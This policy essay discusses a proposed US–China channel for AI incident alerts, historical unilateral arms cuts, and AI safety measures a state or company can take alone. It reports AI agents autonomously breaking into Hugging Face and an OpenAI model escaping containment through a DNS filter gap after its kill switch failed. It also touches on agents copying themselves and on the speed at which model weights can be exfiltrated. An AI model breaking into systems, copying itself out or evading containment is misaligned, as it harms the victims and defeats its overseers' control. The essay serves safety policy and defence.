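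An agent can copy itself to new servers in minutes, so even a perfect report is of little use after three days. A government might reasonably aim to send a first alert within an hour of learning of an incident, an update within six hours and a fuller account within a week. That hour would start too late if a company took two days to decide whether to tell its government.

**Authentication.** The receiver must be sure that the message is real, so the two offices could use digital signatures. Ordinary email and video calls are unsafe because the agent at the centre of the incident may have broken into the email system, and anyone can now fake a minister's face and voice. To set up the signatures, each office would keep a secret key and give the other a matching public key in person, perhaps through an embassy. The sender's computer would use the secret key to produce a code from the text of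 each message, and the receiver's would check the code with the public key. If someone altered even one word, the check would fail. The signature would prove which office had sent the message, but not that the message was true.

The receiving office should confirm receipt within minutes without committing its government to anything, as in Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text hotline. A full reply could follow within, say, 12 hours. The governments could also agree to question each other before retaliating, unless an attack is still doing damage. This promise would be hard to enforce, but it would give cautious officials a reason to ask for more time.

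Washington and Moscow tested their first hotline every hour. For the AI channel, a short daily test would show whether the equipment works. The two offices should also practise with invented incidents a few times a year to check that people can use it. An exercise could include an ambiguous case, such as an agent that a criminal started and then lost control of, to find out whether the two sides would classify it the same way.

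Engineers at the company that runs a model will usually know about an incident before any government does. In Lim and Kok's article on the alert proposal, Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, said private-sector involvement was a key missing element. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the New York talks that American officials meant to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. Nothing about this appeared in the published texts.

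Each leading company could name a few engineers who would answer calls from the government's duty office at any time. They would help write the technical part of a message and check it for trade secrets within a fixed time, but they could not veto the first alert. A company that expects a fine or a lawsuit may still keep quiet. Governments could discourage this by promising not to use a company's report as evidence against it if the company reported promptly, and by punishing companies that hid incidents.

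### A draft warning for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Lim and Kok mention it among the incidents that made calls for common safety standards more urgent. Both companies are American, but developers around the world use the platform, including many in China. Chinese security staff could have noticed strange activity from American servers and suspected an intelligence operation.

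The incident channel did not exist then. The table shows what Washington could have sent Beijing in the first hours if it had. Only the general facts in the second and third rows come from the real incident, and the rest is invented to show the form of a message.

| Part of the message | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Type | Urgent alert, first message on this incident. |
| What happened | AI agents belonging to OpenAI, a US company, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. |
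| Scale | About 700 agents took part. |
| Cause | We believe the agents acted without human direction. We are still checking this. |
| Government role | No US government body ordered or assisted the intrusion. |
| Present state | The company is shutting the agents down. We cannot yet rule out copies on other servers. |
| Possible effect on China | Chinese developers use the platform. We do not know whether the agents reached their accounts or files. |
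| Protective steps | Users should replace their access keys and check files they downloaded recently. |
| Evidence | The annex lists network addresses that the agents used, with times. |
| Request | Please confirm receipt and tell us about any activity that matches the annex. |
| Next message | Within six hours, even if we have nothing new to report. |

The draft leaves out how the agents got in, because the receiver could use the same method against unpatched systems. It also leaves out details of the model's training. Chinese staff would not need either piece of information to protect their networks.

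The annex would be the most useful part because Chinese staff could compare the addresses and times with their own records, block the addresses and look for agents that the Americans had missed. The statement about the government's role would be much less useful by itself, since Washington would deny ordering an attack even if it had ordered one.

### When a message calms the receiver

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the evidence could make. Suppose Beijing has found an American AI agent in an important network and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. Washington then tells Beijing it was an accident. Beijing thinks 80 per cent of governments would say this after a real accident, and 40 per cent would falsely say it after a deliberate attack.

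In 100 such cases, 30 would be deliberate attacks and 70 would be accidents. Beijing would receive 12 false messages from attackers (40 per cent of 30) and 56 true ones after accidents (80 per cent of 70). When Beijing receives a message, the chance of a deliberate attack therefore falls from 30 per cent to 12/68, or about 18 per cent.

Suppose the message contains evidence that only 5 per cent of deliberate attackers could fake, but that 80 per cent of governments could supply after an accident. On average, 1.5 messages would come from attackers and 56 from governments that had suffered an accident. The chance of an attack is then 1.5/57.5, or about 3 per cent.

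| What Beijing receives | Sent after an accident | Sent after a deliberate attack | Beijing's estimate that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | n/a | n/a | 30% |
| A bare message | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| A message with evidence | 80% | 5% | 3% |
| Silence, when it expected a message | 20% | 60% | 56% |

The last row shows a drawback of having a channel. Without one, Beijing can infer very little from silence. Once Washington has promised to report accidents, Beijing will notice when no report comes. In the example, Washington would stay silent after 18 of the 30 attacks and 14 of the 70 accidents, so the chance that an incident met with silence was an attack rises to 18/32, or 56 per cent. A government that opens the channel and then stays silent about an accident out of embarrassment could therefore make a crisis worse.

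A message without evidence helps only if the receiver was already fairly calm. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might start at 80 per cent, and the same message would lower that only to 67 per cent. Even the message with evidence would leave it at 20 per cent, which might be too high for a frightened government to ignore.

Lies would also make the channel less useful over time. If attackers learned that the message worked and began to send it 80 per cent of the time, it would give Beijing no information, and the estimate would stay at 30 per cent. The sender therefore has to provide evidence that an attacker would be unwilling or unable to hand over. Computer logs are weak evidence if the sender could have fabricated them. A complete list of the agents' addresses is better, because Beijing could check it against its own records and use it to block the agents. Few attackers would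 hand over such a list, although an attacker might give up a small group of agents to hide a larger one.

An early warning can also be convincing without an annex, because a deliberate attacker that reports an intrusion before the victim has noticed it gives up surprise. If half of governments would report an accident that early, but only 10 per cent of attackers would report an attack that early, Beijing's estimate of the probability that the intrusion was deliberate would fall from 30 to about 8 per cent. This is a good reason to keep the first message short and leave most of the details for later.

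### Whether the talks need an American lead

Bessent told CNBC in May that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with Beijing "because we are in the lead". He did not think the two would be having such talks if China were that far ahead. In April he had put the US lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald.

His claim may be true of Washington. A government that feels secure can afford to discuss safety, and Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race suggests that rivals are most likely to keep racing when they are nearly level. But his claim does not explain well why Beijing agreed. Limits on AI raised Chinese fears of a trap in 2024, but an incident channel does not, because it does not stop China from catching up.

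Chinese commentators who said that Washington wanted talks because it was losing made a similar argument in reverse. Both arguments are reassuring to domestic audiences because they present the rival as weaker. If Bessent is right, the talks should weaken as the gap closes, whereas if the commentators are right, the talks should intensify. There is too little public evidence so far to test either prediction.

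Sun Chenghao thinks an alert system can work without trust. He told Lim and Kok that to cooperate, the two sides need only acknowledge their "shared vulnerabilities". An escaped American agent could damage Chinese networks whether its developer was ahead of or behind its Chinese rivals, and Chinese models could do the same to the United States.

George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, was more cautious. He counted the New York meeting as a success because both sides promised to keep talking, but thought that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". The calculation in the previous section suggests that Sun and Chen are each partly right. Two frightened governments can set up a channel without trusting each other, and will benefit if it carries evidence they can check. If it carries only assurances, its value depends on trust, specifically on how often each government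 expects the other to lie.

### Leaks, lies and an unused line

Even a careful warning gives the other side information about the sender. If an American laboratory reports that its agents broke into a well-defended network, Chinese officials learn what the model can do and may also learn how quickly the laboratory noticed. Kyle Chan's proposal of selective sharing would limit how much a warning gives away, but he warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes. A sensible rule would be to share what the other side needs to defend itself and withhold how the intrusion worked until the software's owner has fixed the flaw.

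A government could also use the channel to send a false warning meant to cause damage. For example, it could report a dangerous AI agent in its rival's power grid, hoping the rival would shut down part of the grid to look for it. A warning should therefore never oblige the receiver to take a risky step before checking the evidence.

But the sceptics' best-supported fear is that nobody will use the channel. Harjani told Lim and Kok that it was a confidence-building measure "easily within reach", but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. He has good reason to ask, because Beijing declined to answer the countries' military hotline in 2023. An AI alert has an advantage over a call between defence ministers because the receiver can read it and act on it without agreeing to talk. But a country may choose not to send one, since a laboratory accident is embarrassing and often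 easier to hide than a missile launch.

Harjani also expects the channel to do little about competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. That is probably true, but the channel could still be worth having, because a warning could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack even while both countries keep training larger models.

### The chip restrictions of 16 November

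Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power they could not buy. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few, according to AsiaOne.

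The restrictions tested whether AI talks could continue despite the rivalry over chips, which had dominated the Geneva meeting. Xi still attended the summit and asked for more communication on AI safety. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations. Greer's decision to leave chips out of the New York talks may have helped by letting the two sides discuss accidents without first settling that dispute.

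Still, the test was easy in some ways. China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week, and cancelling a meeting with Trump would have spoiled the event. Xi also wanted tariff cuts that the two governments had not yet completed. If AI delegations did not meet in November, the restrictions may have been one reason, though neither government has said so.

Beijing has also been tightening its own controls. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list. The ministries say the aim is to reduce the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly, and that normal international exchanges can continue. Depending on how officials apply the rules, a Chinese engineer who wanted to send Washington the technical annex of a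 warning might first have to find out whether it counted as an export.

Both sides are likely to impose further restrictions, and Beijing has often suspended military contacts to show its displeasure. It could suspend the AI Dialogue too and lose very little. The incident channel would be better protected from suspension if the two governments agreed in writing to keep it open when they suspended other talks, but neither has announced such a rule.

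## Arms reductions without a treaty: the nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and the end of US biological weapons

Rivals can also reduce a danger without negotiating, if one takes a step alone and the other matches it. In autumn 1991 Washington and Moscow began withdrawing thousands of short-range nuclear weapons this way, with no treaty and no inspectors. The United States had also acted alone in 1969, when it gave up biological weapons. Moscow later signed a treaty banning them but secretly expanded its own programme.

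### Osgood's proposal

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out a method for such steps in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He started from the way an arms race feeds itself. Every cold war move brought a matching military reaction, he told a Harvard disarmament group, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). If hostile moves drew hostile replies, he reasoned, friendly moves might draw friendly ones. He called the method GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government that followed it would:

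1. announce a small step in advance and say that it was part of a policy of reducing tension
2. invite the rival to match the step, without demanding a promise first
3. carry out the step on schedule, whatever the rival replied, and preferably where the rival could see it
4. continue with small steps for a while if no answer came, and take larger ones if the rival responded
5. keep enough forces to retaliate throughout

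If the rival did something hostile, Osgood wanted a "measured response". According to Russia Matters, the response should show that the policy was not a sign of weakness, but leave room for further progress.

A government that would refuse a large arms cut may accept the same cut in small steps. Suppose the whole cut would be worth 20 to the government if its rival matched it and −30 if the rival did not, and the government thinks the chances are even. Making the whole cut at once has an expected value of −5, so the government refuses. But it could make a tenth of the cut and wait. If the rival did nothing, the government would lose 3 and could stop. If the rival matched that step and all the later ones, the government would gain 20. The expected value is now half of 20 minus half of 3, or 8.5. If the government kept going without a response, as Osgood advised, it would lose another 3 with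 each step. The calculation also assumes that the government can tell whether the rival has matched a step.

### Kennedy's test suspension

On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy said in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Nikita Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop building strategic bombers. On 5 August the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the exchange "the Kennedy experiment" and described it as a trial of Osgood's idea.

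The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says the suspension quickly led to the treaty. The timing fits, but Khrushchev had agreed to the test ban talks before Kennedy announced them in the speech. Burr and Montford (2003) describe the treaty as the outcome of years of effort to ban all tests. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Moscow was quarrelling with Beijing and had reason to want calmer relations with the West. Stopping atmospheric tests was also a small sacrifice, since both countries had finished large series of them in late 1962 and could keep testing underground.

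According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the treaty appeared to be a success, but talks on limiting missiles took years to begin even though they could have followed at once. By autumn the exchange of gestures had slowed, partly because West Germany and other allies were uneasy about it.

Kennedy's suspension probably made the treaty easier to reach, but the Soviet Union already wanted an agreement. When Mikhail Gorbachev paused Soviet testing two decades later, the United States did not match him because it wanted to keep testing. In both cases, a country that cheated would have gained very little, because others could detect an atmospheric test or a large underground one and resume their own testing.

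### The announcements of 1991 and 1992

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. President George H. W. Bush wanted to reduce nuclear dangers while he still had Gorbachev as a partner, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A treaty would have taken too long. Bush and Gorbachev had just signed one on strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons after nearly a decade of negotiation, and it allowed seven years for the cuts.

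On 27 September Bush announced large withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant mainly for use on or near a battlefield. He also took strategic bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. Gorbachev learned of the plan only hours before the announcement. According to the White House record of their telephone call, he asked whether the steps were unilateral. Bush replied that the United States would spell out its own steps and, in some categories, how the Soviet Union could take similar ones. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, says that only the proposals for talks and for a later treaty on strategic weapons required reciprocity.

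Gorbachev replied on 5 October. The Soviet Union broke up in December, and in January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended the promises.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too | Repeats the promise and ends production |
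| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft based on land | Remove all, destroy many, store the rest | Remove all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
| Warheads for air defence missiles | Already retired | Remove from units, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Weapons for other tactical aircraft | Keep | Store them if the United States does the same | Destroy half |

Gorbachev also announced a cut of 700,000 troops and a pause in nuclear testing, and he offered to destroy all naval tactical nuclear weapons if the United States did the same. The United States declined, and its chiefs of staff told the services to keep the ability to put the stored weapons back on ships.

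The withdrawals were fast. By May 1992 Russia had brought the tactical weapons home from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. The United States finished destroying its ground-launched warheads, about 2,150 in all, in 2003.

The Soviet numbers are much less certain. Estimates of the tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. In November 1991 the CIA calculated that Gorbachev would destroy almost 75 per cent of it if he kept his promises, according to an excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media. The agency doubted that he could keep them without American help. Cuts of that size would have left roughly 3,000 to 5,500 warheads.

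### Why neither side waited for inspectors

Both governments were afraid of losing track of warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. At the end of 1991, 3,429 strategic warheads were outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Tactical weapons were a more immediate worry because they were often smaller, easier to steal and scattered more widely. Soviet generals wanted them out of the republics that were about to become independent, especially Ukraine. Washington could therefore expect Moscow to move the weapons to Russia for its own protection.

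Each side also had more ordinary reasons. An American military study had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, though the Pentagon's civilian policy staff still wanted to keep them. Germans disliked having short-range weapons that would explode on German soil if used, and the US Navy had trouble visiting ports in Japan and New Zealand because of the nuclear weapons on its ships. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's whole package, including the troop cuts, would save about 11 billion roubles.

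Russia Matters presents Bush's announcement as a second success for Osgood's approach. Bush did act first and invite a reply, but he was also accepting proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, including one on naval weapons that the Americans had firmly rejected. He therefore had good reason to expect a favourable answer. Kennedy and Bush both offered a step that the other side already wanted, so it is hard to tell from these cases how well the approach would work on an unwilling rival.

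Moscow refused Bush's proposal that both countries give up all land-based missiles carrying several warheads. These missiles made up a larger share of the Soviet force than of the American one. General Fyodor Ladygin told the Americans that the two countries had about equal numbers of strategic warheads, and that the change would leave the United States with twice as many. The presidents included a version of the proposal in a 1993 treaty, which never took effect. Without a negotiated exchange, Moscow would accept only the steps that served its own interests.

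### Whether Russia kept its promises

American officials flew to Moscow the day after Gorbachev's speech. A Soviet account of the talks, *Record of the Main Content of Consulations* (1991), shows that the two sides arranged little verification. The lead American, Reginald Bartholomew, said he did not want to negotiate over each side's unilateral steps, but he offered regular information on schedules and procedures. When the Soviets asked about confidence-building measures and about sharing information on how each country would destroy its warheads, the Americans insisted that the steps were unilateral, according to the National Security Archive.

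Washington turned down a chance to learn more from an unusually open Soviet government. But warhead inspections would have exposed design secrets and taken a long time to arrange, and the Soviet Union was less than three months from dissolution. Speed mattered more that autumn, although the gap in information has lasted 35 years.

At the same meeting Bartholomew asked whether Moscow would have any nuclear warheads left for ground-launched missiles with less than intercontinental range. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexei Obukhov said it would not. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US State Department now lists warheads for such missiles, along with nuclear mines, in the Russian arsenal. If the department is right, Russia either kept weapons it had promised to destroy or built new ones. Because the promises were political statements, Russia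 could do either without withdrawing from a treaty.

The overall total looks better for Russia. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,794 tactical warheads, fewer than the CIA's calculation would have left. About 767 are for the navy and 488 for aircraft, leaving roughly 540 for ground missiles and for air, missile and coastal defence. The group has little confidence in these figures because most of the launchers can also fire conventional weapons. The group's earlier estimate, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* still cites, was 1,477. They raised it after the US military published its own figure, and they did not report seeing any new warheads.

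The US military predicted in 2020 that Russia's tactical arsenal would grow significantly, but this has not happened. Kristensen and colleagues also see no sign that Russia normally keeps the warheads on their launchers, so this part of the withdrawal may still be in effect. But a Russian nuclear storage site is nearly finished in Belarus, which gave up its last tactical warheads in 1992.

Russia refuses to negotiate over tactical nuclear weapons, which it sees as making up for NATO's stronger conventional forces. In February 2026 a US under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would return to sea the kind of weapon that Bush removed.

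### The end of US biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research. Nixon gave up a programme that had just reached maturity after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

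Nixon had other reasons to end the program. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and an epidemic could spread back to the side that started it. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also potentially cheap, so poorer countries could learn from American research how to threaten the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made the ban international. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that concealed much of its weapons work. Its scientists worked on smallpox and on plague that resisted antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at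 least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and the first official admission of the leak came from Yeltsin in 1992.

The Soviet programme was already decades old when Nixon announced his decision, and the announcement did not reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed it. American deception may have added to their disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, which would have undermined the president's true statement. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* examines some of the decision's unintended consequences.

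### Whether Nixon was still right

Keeping American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from a Soviet smallpox attack, though a critic could say that Nixon gave the Soviet Union a monopoly on a terrible weapon. Such an attack could have been even deadlier by 1980, because most countries had stopped vaccinating after the disease disappeared. But an American stock would only have given Washington another way to retaliate, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. An American programme would also have given Moscow a better excuse for its own, and could have had an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk.

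Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons programme therefore still looks right, even though the Soviet Union cheated. It was worth making whatever the Soviet Union did. The treaty deserved more suspicion. It helped the United States by discouraging other countries from starting programmes, but a Soviet signature was no reason to spend less on vaccines, disease detection or intelligence.

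### What separates the two cases

| | Tactical nuclear withdrawals | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Did each side gain from its own step? | Yes, both feared losing warheads and had weapons they no longer needed | The United States did, but Soviet leaders apparently thought they would not |
| Could the rival see the step? | Partly, since it could learn of withdrawals but not confirm destruction | Hardly, since a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory |
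| Could a government reverse it? | Easily for stored weapons, slowly for destroyed ones | Yes, but it would need years to rebuild a full programme |
| What could a cheat gain? | Little, while both sides kept thousands of strategic warheads | A secret weapon, though one that nuclear retaliation could deter |

The two cases differ most in what each side gained from its own step. Soviet generals wanted tactical weapons out of Ukraine, so they had a reason to withdraw them whether or not they trusted Bush. Nobody with similar influence in Moscow seems to have wanted to close the biological weapons laboratories.

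Being able to see a rival's cuts matters most when a government plans to go further if the rival responds. In the earlier example, a trial step raised the expected value of an arms cut from −5 to 8.5, because the government could stop if the rival did nothing. If a dishonest rival can pretend to match every step, the government will make the whole cut, and the expected value falls back to −5. Nixon did not face this problem, because his decision did not depend on a Soviet reply.

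A step that can be reversed is safer for the side that moves first, but it is also less convincing. The naval weapons that Washington kept in storage protected the United States in case the Soviet Union reversed course, but they also gave Soviet planners a reason to keep some of their own.

Finally, states can tolerate poor verification more easily when cheating would gain the other side little. A few hundred hidden nuclear artillery shells would not have protected either country from the other's long-range missiles. Moscow's biological weapons were more dangerous because it might have been able to start an epidemic without being identified. The threat of nuclear retaliation is much weaker when the victim does not know who attacked.

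## AI safety measures a state or company can take alone

President Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally because the United States was better off without them whatever Moscow did. Governments and companies can judge AI safety measures the same way, by asking whether each one would leave them better off even if the rival did nothing. Five of the six measures below pass that test, at least in their main form. The exception is slowing down AI development, which passes only for short periods and caused a long public dispute in 2026.

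| Measure | Main cost | Gain if the rival does nothing | Can the rival see it? | When it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Security staff and slower research | Thieves cannot copy the model | Partly, when its own spies fail | Whatever the rival does |
| Defending infrastructure | Money and downtime | Fewer successful attacks from anyone | Partly, since many software fixes are public | Whatever the rival does |
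| Human control of grave military decisions | Minutes lost in a crisis | The country's own software cannot start a war | It can read the rules but hardly check the practice | Nuclear weapons: whatever the rival does. Fast battlefield weapons: if the rival probably does the same |
| Publishing safety frameworks and test results | Embarrassment and some lost secrets | Outsiders can find mistakes | Yes, though it cannot tell what is missing | Whatever the rival does, with dangerous details removed |
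| Rules for halting systems and judging attacks | Wasted computing time and slower retaliation | Fewer runaway systems and mistaken reprisals | Only if someone publishes them | Whatever the rival does |
| Slowing or pausing development | Part of any lead | Time to fix known problems | It sees releases but not training | Weeks: whatever the rival does. Many months: if the rival probably does the same. A lasting limit: only with checks |

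### Guarding model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the full result of its training and can train away its safeguards. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking in over the internet, and describes five levels of security. The highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need government help to reach it.

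One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, as Anthropic has done since 2025. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing. The same limit would slow an AI agent that tried to copy itself out, but it also slows researchers' ordinary work.

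Guarding model weights is worth doing even if the rival leaves its own models unguarded, but it does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Lim and Kok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Guarding weights matters less to the Chinese developers that publish theirs, although they still have unreleased models to protect.

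### Defending infrastructure

AI can help defenders find flaws in software before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders may have an advantage. The company wants governments to give defenders advanced models and to require AI developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to deal with old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI would profit from selling those models, but hospitals and power companies need the maintenance regardless of who supplies the tools.

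When an American company fixes a widely used program, Chinese users can usually install the fix too. That is no reason for Washington to hold back, since the flaw also endangered American users. A more serious drawback is that attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so organisations that install fixes slowly may be in more danger for a while.

The scientists at Pugwash argued that missile defences could make a first strike more tempting. That argument is much weaker for cyber defences, even very strong ones, because criminals attack networks every day and no government could be confident of stopping a determined rival.

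China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks and encourages the use of AI in network security. In the United States, companies have done much of the new work. Anthropic, for example, gave selected organisations access to Mythos.

### Human control of grave military decisions

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers early-warning systems, which the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi leaves open. The defence authorisation act for 2025 then included a statement of national policy that AI should not undermine the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but it set no penalty for breaking that policy.

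China's published doctrine puts its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A government that keeps such a promise does not have to decide within minutes whether to launch. However, the Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch on warning of an attack, which would bring back much of the time pressure.

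A country gives up little by keeping a human in control of its nuclear weapons, as long as some of them would survive a first strike. If it has missile submarines at sea, it can take ten minutes to check a warning and still be able to retaliate.

Human control is harder for a state to adopt alone for battlefield weapons, because a crew that has to approve every shot at a swarm of incoming drones may lose to an enemy whose guns fire automatically. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows weapons that choose their own targets. A military would accept a stricter rule only if it expected its rival to accept it too. The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November will therefore be harder to keep than the nuclear pledge if it does apply to every military decision.

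### Publishing safety frameworks and test results

A safety framework sets out which abilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. When a company publishes its framework and test results, outside researchers can find mistakes, and other developers can look for the same problems in their own models. These benefits do not require the rival to publish anything. But a detailed account of how a model hacks or designs pathogens could help an attacker and would reveal to the rival how advanced the developer is. Anthropic removed parts of its August 2026 risk report before publishing it.

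The American rules are mostly voluntary. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but a national framework proposed by the White House would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The government had still not published its procedure for reviewing frontier models by 9 September, when a group of organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A secret review can do little to reassure Beijing, even if it improves the model.

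On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
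3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the provision for outside audits has a large loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the timetable supports her concern. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, while minimum standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore have to start work before the standards are set.

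China relies more on its regulators. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to assess its security and register with the internet authority, which is concerned with political content as well as safety. According to the studies reviewed by Siddiqui and colleagues, China's approach is centralised and includes licences for some systems, while the United States has a more market-driven approach. The studies also describe a Chinese safety standard that requires developers to disclose certain information about their models.

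China's national AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance rather than law. A government standards committee published it in September 2024, and a second version a year later gives more attention to loss of control and to misuse for weapons of mass destruction. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their work. These commitments resemble those of Western companies and are as hard for outsiders to check.

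### Halting a system and judging an attack

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. It got out through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and the company's kill switch then failed. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

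Such a system will sometimes stop harmless work, and a company has to decide how many false alarms to accept. If a needless stop costs $100,000 in computing time and an escape would cost $50 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 in 500. Staff should therefore be able to halt a job on a fairly weak suspicion, without first persuading a manager who wants the training to finish on time.

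China's governance framework deals mainly with the users of AI. Its first version advises organisations in critical fields not to rely completely on AI decisions and to be ready to switch quickly to people or older systems. The national emergency plan, which the leadership revised in early 2025, lists AI alongside epidemics and cyberattacks among the dangers that officials must prepare for. This gives local officials a reason to prepare for an AI accident, but the plan is too general to specify when an engineer should shut down a model.

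Governments also need a rule for deciding whether an incident was an attack. In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive made the FBI the lead agency for investigating major cyber incidents, but it predates AI agents that can break into networks on their own. An updated rule could require investigators to consider whether an agent acted without orders, and to question the rival through the new incident channel, before the president considers retaliation. Defenders could block the intrusion in the meantime, so the delay would do little harm unless only a counterattack could stop the damage.

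### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its own development twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

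After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during this second pause, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that these documents could not yet be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

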